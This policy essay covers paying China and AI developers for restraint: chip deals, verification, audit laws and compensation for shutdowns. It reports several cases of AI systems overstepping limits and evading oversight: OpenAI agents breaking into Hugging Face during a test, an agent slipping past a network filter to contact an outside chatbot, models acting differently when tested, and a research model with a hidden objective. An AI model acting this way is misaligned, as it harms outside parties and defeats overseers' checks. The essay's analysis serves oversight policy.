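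A 2025 draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The agreement offers states mutual restraint more than payment. Its main attraction for a state that gives up development is that its rivals do too, while everyone can keep using current, safe AI applications. That might be enough for a government that fears superintelligence, but one that doubts the danger would mainly see what it was losing.

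### Opening the chip supply in return for a ban on self-improvement

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a September 2026 article from the Institute for Law & AI, contains the most specific proposal for compensating China. Both countries would accept a ban on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to automate AI development). In return for China's agreement, the United States would let China buy chips on equal terms with American companies.

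The article argues that export limits and a deal work against each other. American limits leave China with fewer chips, so its best hope of catching up is to find better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. AI systems that carry out research could speed up that search. If China accepts the ban while the chip limits stay in place, it gives up this way of catching up, and the United States keeps its larger stock of chips. The institute considers such a deal "strictly worse" for China than no deal, and thinks the same reasoning applies to testing requirements that slow both countries down. If China expected permanent American dominance, it might rush to catch up or even consider attacking chip factories in Taiwan.

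The participation condition shows what this argument depends on. Let g be what China gives up by not automating its own research, h what it gains because the United States also stops, and b the value of the chips it receives. China should accept if

b + h ≥ g.

If g is 100 and h is 60, China needs chips worth at least 40 to accept the ban. If h is 120, it should accept without payment.

The institute assumes that h is smaller than g. That may be wrong, because automated research also needs chips to run the AI researchers and test their ideas. The United States has more chips, so unrestricted automation could widen its lead, and China might gain from a ban even while export limits continued. The Chinese government may also value a lower risk of losing control of AI. But the institute has a good point about the long run, because China would have little prospect of ever catching up if automation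 stopped while the chip limits remained.

The United States would be making a large concession. The article accepts that Chinese systems could catch up with American ones and might overtake them. It compares the deal to Cold War treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union with roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because those treaties did not require one side to supply the other with the means to build more.

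### The case for keeping the chip limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wants both export controls and an agreement with China, according to the Institute for Law & AI's summary of his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He also proposes better security at American laboratories and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a competitor's outputs. The agreement would ban some dangerous uses of AI, require models to be tested before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The two countries could also pause AI development together if the risks became too high.

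These measures are compatible if the limits give the United States time. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its systems safer without being overtaken, but it loses that option if it sells its lead. The United States could also offer to lift the limits in a later deal. The institute agrees and opposes lifting them before then. The disagreement is about what happens afterwards, since China cannot hope to bargain away limits that American politicians intend to keep permanently. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the limits, though this does not make his argument wrong.

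Others doubt that China would keep its side of a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that the Chinese government has little willingness to make and keep serious commitments on AI safety, and favours maximum pressure alongside a narrow dialogue. If that is right, verification matters more than how much is offered. Offering to trade away export controls may also do harm before any deal exists, because allies have less reason to enforce controls that Washington might soon drop, and chip companies have more reason to keep up their relationships with Chinese customers.

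One compromise, proposed in AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, is to peg the quality of exported chips to the performance of chips China already makes, in order to preserve a fixed American advantage. This limits the harm from sales but also their value as compensation, since China would receive little that it could not produce.

### Which payments the payer can take back

The four forms of payment differ in what the recipient keeps if it breaks the agreement.

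| Payment | What the payer can stop | What the recipient keeps | Effect on the capability being limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | New shipments, software updates, repairs | The chips | Raises it for years |
| Rented computing | All further use, almost at once | Any models it has trained and copied | Raises it while the rental lasts, and through those models |
| Access to AI models | All further use, almost at once | Outputs, which it can use for distillation | Helps with research and programming |
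| Cash | Later instalments | The money already paid | None directly, but cash can buy chips |

Chips are unusual as compensation because they can raise the capability that the agreement is meant to limit. A developer that receives chips in return for restraint can later use them to break that promise, whereas North Korea could not have used fuel oil to make plutonium. In the model, each delivery raises c, the amount the recipient saves by cheating.

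Suppose the payer delivers chips worth 150 a year in return for a limit that at first costs the recipient 100. Inspectors have an even chance of catching a cheat, δ is 0.9 and there is no other penalty. An honest recipient makes a profit of 50 a year, so V is 500, and its expected loss from cheating is

0.5 × (150 + 0.9 × 500) = 300.

That is three times what cheating saves. Now suppose that the chips already delivered raise the value of breaking the limit to 140. The yearly profit falls to 10 and V to 100, so the expected loss becomes

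0.5 × (150 + 0.9 × 100) = 120.

The recipient is still better off in the agreement than outside it, but it would now gain more by cheating than by complying. To deter this, the payer would have to raise the payment to 154 a year, and if it provided the increase as chips, it would further increase the value of cheating.

Rented computing avoids much of this problem because the payer keeps the hardware and can release computing time month by month as the recipient passes inspections. But when the rental ends, the recipient can keep copies of any models it trained. Access to AI models is equally easy to cut off, though it fits badly with a ban on recursive self-improvement because the best available models are also the most useful for automating research. Cash is the safest payment if the aim is to keep capability low, and the payer can put it in escrow. A rich government that can't buy the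 chips it wants at any price may find cash less attractive.

Most of the chips in the Qatari deal are for American-owned data centres in the Gulf. This is a useful compromise because the companies can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, while the host gains investment and nearby computing. But the host controls the land and electricity, and could seize the data centres in a crisis. Data centres in the Gulf are also exposed to war. Strikes in March 2026 hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data stored in only one of its zones there.

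Engineers could also build chips that stop working unless the seller renews a permission. The seller could then cut off chips it had sold almost as easily as chips it rented out, but buyers would find them less attractive. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold to China, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches. A government that fears depending on the United States would probably demand a large discount for a chip that Washington could turn off.

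### What inspectors can check and what they cannot

Inspectors could check the size of a large data centre fairly easily. Satellite images can show its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors on site could compare the chips' serial numbers with sales records.

A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away. This works only if the chip holds a secret key that proves which chip is answering. Nvidia has developed optional software that can locate its chips.

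It is harder to establish who is using the chips. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also requires data centres and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers.

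The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a rating of about 16,000, so 12 million equals roughly 750 of them. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a figure of about 330 because it counts a newer, faster chip. Even 750 H100s can do a lot of work. At 40 percent of a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform about

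750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴

operations in a year. That is close to the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The rule may slow down Chinese developers, but its threshold would be too high for a treaty that aimed to catch every training run of that size.

Chips have also got past the existing controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Both cases involved hardware that someone could in principle have found and counted.

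What a chip is computing is harder still to verify. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record the state of the model they are working on and that developers keep a log of their training. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips and check that the records match the log. If a share f of the declared chips has done forbidden work and inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding at least one is

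1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of chips are misused, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip. Nobody has yet tested such a system between rival governments, and developers would worry about revealing trade secrets. Checks would also miss chips that a country has not declared, and a strict limit at declared sites could push work into hidden ones, as North Korea's nuclear freeze may have done.

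A ban on recursive self-improvement would be especially difficult to check. The same AI system can write software for a bank or improve a training algorithm, and the chips would look equally busy either way. Developers already use AI to help write most kinds of code, so the parties would first have to agree on how much automation to allow. The Institute for Law & AI does not explain how inspectors would check the ban. At present the United States could verify a limit on very large declared training sites much better than a limit on automated research. If p is close to zero for automated research, no number of chips offered in return will make compliance worthwhile for a government that wants to cheat.

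### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The talks between the United States and China are far less ambitious than these proposals. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither text mentions chips, payment or a limit on development.

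On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a step towards an obligation to evaluate models, since each side would learn what the other's tests can detect, but it would not oblige anyone to use the tests.

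Even the incident channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Domestic reporting would help any later agreement, because a government cannot ensure that companies hold back if it does not follow their work. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the dialogue to go further and discuss slowing AI development.

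The remote-access rule came out three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's foreign ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. At the summit both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz).

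In under a year, the United States loosened its chip limits and then tightened them again. It obtained no restraint on AI in return for loosening them, and when it tightened them it did not offer to lift them in exchange for restraint. China might reasonably conclude that its access to chips depends more on American politics than on anything it does about AI safety. A credible offer would have to link chip access explicitly to AI safety and remain in force even if the US government changed its mind. The next opportunity to discuss such an offer is in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

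## Paying AI developers to accept evaluation or shutdown

A government can legally require things of companies on its own territory, so before paying a developer to do something, it should ask whether it could require it instead. Outside evaluation is cheap enough that leading developers agreed to it in 2026 without payment, and Illinois has made yearly audits compulsory from 2028. A shutdown can cost a developer over a hundred times as much as an evaluation, and the 2026 commitments let the companies decide whether to stop.

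### What each obligation costs

An evaluation takes employees' time and computing power. It may also delay a release, and outsiders who see a company's secrets might leak them. The table estimates these costs for a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue. The other assumptions are illustrative.

| Cost | Assumption | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 people for three months, at $1 million a year each | 7.5 |
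| Computing | 1,400 chips for 30 days, at $2.50 an hour each | 2.5 |
| Exposure of secrets | 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that costs $10 billion | 10 |
| Delay | Two weeks' wait for a model that would add 5% to revenue | 125 |
| Total | | 145 |

Most of the total cost comes from delay. If evaluators worked alongside the developer's own staff and finished before the planned release, the cost would fall to about $20 million. Starting early therefore saves far more than reimbursing staff and computing costs would.

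A shutdown costs the developer its sales, leaves its chips idle, breaks contracts with customers and lets rivals get ahead. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, 90 days without sales would forgo

$65 billion × 90/365 ≈ $16 billion.

This is an upper bound on the profit lost from those sales, because the company would save electricity and some other running costs. Rent on idle chips is not an extra loss, since the company would owe it either way. But penalties for broken contracts and customers who never come back would add to the company's losses.

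Stopping a single training run is much cheaper, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. If 100,000 chips stood idle for 90 days at $2.50 an hour, the cost would be $540 million, or less if the developer found other work for them. Developers would also fall behind their rivals less if they all stopped together. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so the government would probably have to organise a joint pause.

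With no other penalty, the smallest one-off payment in arrears that deters cheating is again c/p, the cost divided by the chance of detection.

| Obligation | Cheating certain to be caught | Even chance | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation without delay | $20 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Evaluation with a two-week delay | $145 million | $290 million | $1.45 billion |
| One training run stopped for 90 days | $540 million | $1.08 billion | $5.4 billion |
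| All sales stopped for 90 days | $16 billion | $32 billion | $160 billion |

The last figure is more than twice the developer's yearly revenue, so no plausible payer could make up for such weak inspection with money.

### What developers have accepted without payment

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the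 models' design. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports, needs approval first.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report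 in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to strengthen internal controls and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A weak common standard can thus help a company justify doing less than it first promised.

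OpenAI has also paused some of its own training. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported, and said it would resume once it was confident in new safeguards.

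These pauses probably served OpenAI's interests, because another attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. They also cost much less than stopping sales. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model six days after the August hold ended. The company chose the condition for restarting and decides whether that condition has been met. Under a shutdown obligation, someone else could hold the company to a condition agreed in advance.

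AI developers now often pay for their own evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while nonprofits in the pilot projects would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

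### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois has gone further than the voluntary pledges. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act, and must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developers also share the state's administrative costs.

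The state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors all the materials they reasonably need. Developers can require auditors to read sensitive documents on the premises and can restrict copying. A developer pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The fines for failing to have the audit done are low, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A missing audit would almost certainly be detected, so the fine needs only to match the cost of the audit. But a thorough audit could easily cost more than $1 million. Developers may comply anyway to protect their reputations. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

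The committee also describes a federal discussion draft that would make large developers hire a licensed verifier twice a year. If a government can obtain evaluation this way, paying every developer for it would mostly fund evaluations that would happen anyway. Payment might still help secure what developers currently withhold, such as publication without their approval or a delay to a release while tests continue.

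### The legal reward that California dropped

Legal protection is a form of compensation that costs the government almost nothing. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and developers. Certification would have been an affirmative defence, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so a certified developer could have used it to defeat a claim over injury or property damage unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

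Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, after legislators removed both protections. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore offer the audit as evidence in court, but isn't guaranteed to benefit from it.

The protection could have been valuable. A developer with a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay a $5 billion judgment, for example, has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If certification halved that chance, it would be worth $50 million a year, well above the $20 million cost of the evaluation in the earlier example. The protection would also suit a conditional bargain, because a developer would lose it along with its certificate. But injured people would recover less in damages, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the injuries.

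Under the law as signed, a state agency is to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. The organisations may charge market rates, but their pay must not depend on their findings. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a first in the nation, although Virginia's governor had approved a framework for such organisations in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

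A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444, still contains a legal reward. It would protect developers from liability for some very serious harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met conditions including publishing a safety protocol. Publishing a protocol is much easier than passing an independent evaluation, so the protection would be generous compared with what the public received in return.

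### Ways to pay a developer

A payer could reimburse the cost of evaluation, provide computing power, rent idle chips, put money in escrow or hold a deposit from the developer. Anthropic has proposed something close to reimbursement. The other options are illustrations borrowed from other industries.

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend financially on the developer they examine. Paying evaluators is probably a better use of public money than reimbursing developers for evaluation costs, because many evaluators are small nonprofits and the developers are rich. If a payer did reimburse developers, it should use fixed rates per test, much as the ozone fund pays by the kilogram.

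A government or cloud company could offer credits for free computing time to developers that pass an evaluation. Credits would appeal most to small developers, which may struggle to afford computing. Developers could also use them to build the more capable systems that worry the payer, so the payer might limit the credits to safety testing.

The payer could rent a developer's chips during a pause and either leave them switched off or lend them to safety researchers. In the earlier example, the rental would cost $540 million for 90 days. Similarly, electricity grid operators already pay factories to cut their consumption when power is short. Such schemes depend on an honest baseline of normal use. In 2013, the Rumford Paper Company in Maine agreed to a $10 million penalty after federal investigators found that its mill had inflated its baseline. The mill normally generated much of its own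 power, but it had bought more from the grid while the operator was measuring its usual consumption.

A developer that stops selling may lose customers for good, and the payer would then have less reason to pay. A bank could hold the full sum in escrow from the start and release a share after each month in which inspectors confirmed that sales remained stopped. This would protect the developer from nonpayment, but it would not make cheating by the developer easier to detect.

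**A deposit forfeited on breach.** A developer could put down its own money and lose it if it broke the agreement. Coal companies in the United States post similar bonds before they start mining and get them back once they have restored the land. If the payment b just covers the cost c, the compliance condition p(b + D) ≥ c gives the smallest deposit D as

D = c(1 − p)/p.

If the chance of detection is 50%, a 90-day halt to sales would require a $16 billion payment to the developer and a $16 billion deposit from it. The payer saves $16 billion compared with the payment in the table above, since the deposit replaces the extra reward. If the chance of detection is 10%, the deposit would be $144 billion, which few developers could raise. Deposits suit evaluation better, because an evaluation that costs $20 million would need a deposit of only $180 million at the same 10% chance.

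A deposit also exposes honest developers to losses from inspectors' mistakes. If inspectors had a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, an honest developer with $32 billion at stake would have an expected loss of $320 million. It would want the payment increased by that amount and a right of appeal.

### When an order to stop would require compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In two wartime cases, whether the government owed compensation depended partly on whether it had taken over the property. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had taken over a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that it had to pay for the losses it caused. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the government had ordered gold mines to close to free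 their workers and equipment for more essential mining. The Court refused compensation, partly because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

An order to stop a training run looks more like the closure of the gold mines. If the government instead took over a data centre to run its own models, it would probably have to pay.

Courts judge most other restrictions by the test in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner loses, how much the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Claims over temporary halts are hard to win. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

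A permanent ban would give the developer a stronger case for compensation, but it might still lose. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) generally requires compensation when a rule removes all the economic value of land, but the Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. Governments can also act against a danger that the property itself creates without paying for the property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court allowed Virginia to order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without paying for the value of the trees. Courts might treat an order to delete a dangerous model the same way, though a developer could argue that its model was worth billions and that the danger was unproven.

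Evaluation raises a different problem because it can expose trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. It held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a company's pesticide data after promising to keep them confidential, but not for data the company had submitted knowing that disclosure was allowed. A legislature can therefore reduce the government's risk of owing compensation by stating clearly in advance what evaluators may publish.

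The chance of an unpaid order also affects what a developer would accept voluntarily. Suppose that if it refuses a payment, there is a probability r that the government will lawfully order the same stop for nothing. Refusing then has an expected cost of rc, so the developer should accept a payment of

b ≥ (1 − r)c.

For the $16 billion shutdown, a 75 percent chance of an order would lower the smallest acceptable payment to $4 billion. That payment would meet only the participation condition. At present, r, the chance of an order, is probably low for a broad shutdown in the United States. President Donald Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, and his administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate developers.

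A developer can sue an American payer for breach of contract, a protection Ukraine lacked when it closed Chernobyl before its loans were settled. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after it had promised savings banks favourable accounting rules and Congress then changed them. A contract that clearly put the risk of a change in the law on the government would protect a developer better than a political promise.

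### Whether the public should pay

Payment can win cooperation that the law can't yet compel. Illinois audits do not start until 2028, and no state can order a company in another country to stop. A developer also knows things about its models that an inspector might never think to ask about, and it is more likely to volunteer them if it is paid. In an emergency, a developer that has agreed on a price could switch off a model within days, while a contested shutdown order might spend months in court.

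The case against paying developers starts from the view that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Governments do not usually pay a factory to stop polluting a river. Among the factors that should shape AI rules, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes responsibility for the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. For the safety of a new model, that party will often be the developer. Making developers pay also gives them a reason to design models that are cheaper to test and control.

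Another objection is the cost. The $16 billion for one company's 90-day halt is about 23 times the Multilateral Fund's entire budget for 2027–2029.

Payment could also lead companies to begin projects just to be paid to stop them, much as factories made extra HFC-23 to earn credits. If a company could start a training run for $100 million and receive $540 million for abandoning it, it would profit from runs it never meant to finish. The payer could limit this by counting only chips the company had under contract before the scheme was announced, and by refusing to pay for later projects. Companies that expected a scheme could still inflate their plans before the announcement, which would be harder to prevent.

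Whether a developer deserves payment should depend a good deal on why it has to stop. Taxpayers have little reason to compensate OpenAI for a pause that followed its own agents' attack on another company. A developer with a good safety record has a better claim if it has to stop because its government signed a treaty with China, since it would bear a cost for everyone's benefit. Even then, the government could reasonably pay for idle chips and broken contracts but not for the profits the company had hoped to make.

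### Checking an evaluation and a shutdown

Payment to a developer for accepting evaluation should depend on whether the evaluators received the access they needed. If it depended on a favourable result, the developer would have a reason to hide problems and choose lenient evaluators. METR has said that its reports on Anthropic will describe the limits of its access. Readers will then be able to see what METR could not check, although they will still have to rely on METR's account.

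Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. They can calculate a cryptographic hash of the model's file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, and compare it with the hash of the working copy in later spot checks. A matching hash does not show that the tests were good, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

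One way to test the evaluators is to hide a known fault in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that an evaluation by outsiders with limited access can be honest and still miss the main problem. Private interviews with employees can also help if employees do not fear losing their jobs for speaking openly.

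Customers can easily confirm that a developer has stopped selling access to a model, because the service stops responding, but it is much harder to confirm that the developer has stopped using the model internally. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, would take up about a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has slightly more memory than that, so one or two servers could run a hidden copy. Inspectors can check an entire data centre more easily by metering its electricity, much as anyone could see that a closed reactor had stopped supplying power.

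The developer could encrypt the model and share control of the key with an outside custodian, so that neither could run it alone. This would protect the encrypted copies but could not prove that nobody had kept another copy. Employees might report a hidden copy, and the Illinois law protects some who report violations of the act. A payer could also offer a reward for reporting hidden copies.

A large payment can partly make up for poor detection of internal use. Suppose the developer would receive $16 billion after 90 days but would forfeit all of it if anyone discovered a secret copy in use. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, the expected loss from secret use would be $1.6 billion. That would deter a developer that valued the secret use at $1 billion, but not one that could gain $3 billion by using the model to improve its successor. Holding back part of the money for a year or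 two after the shutdown would help, because employees would have more time to report secret use while the developer could still lose that money.
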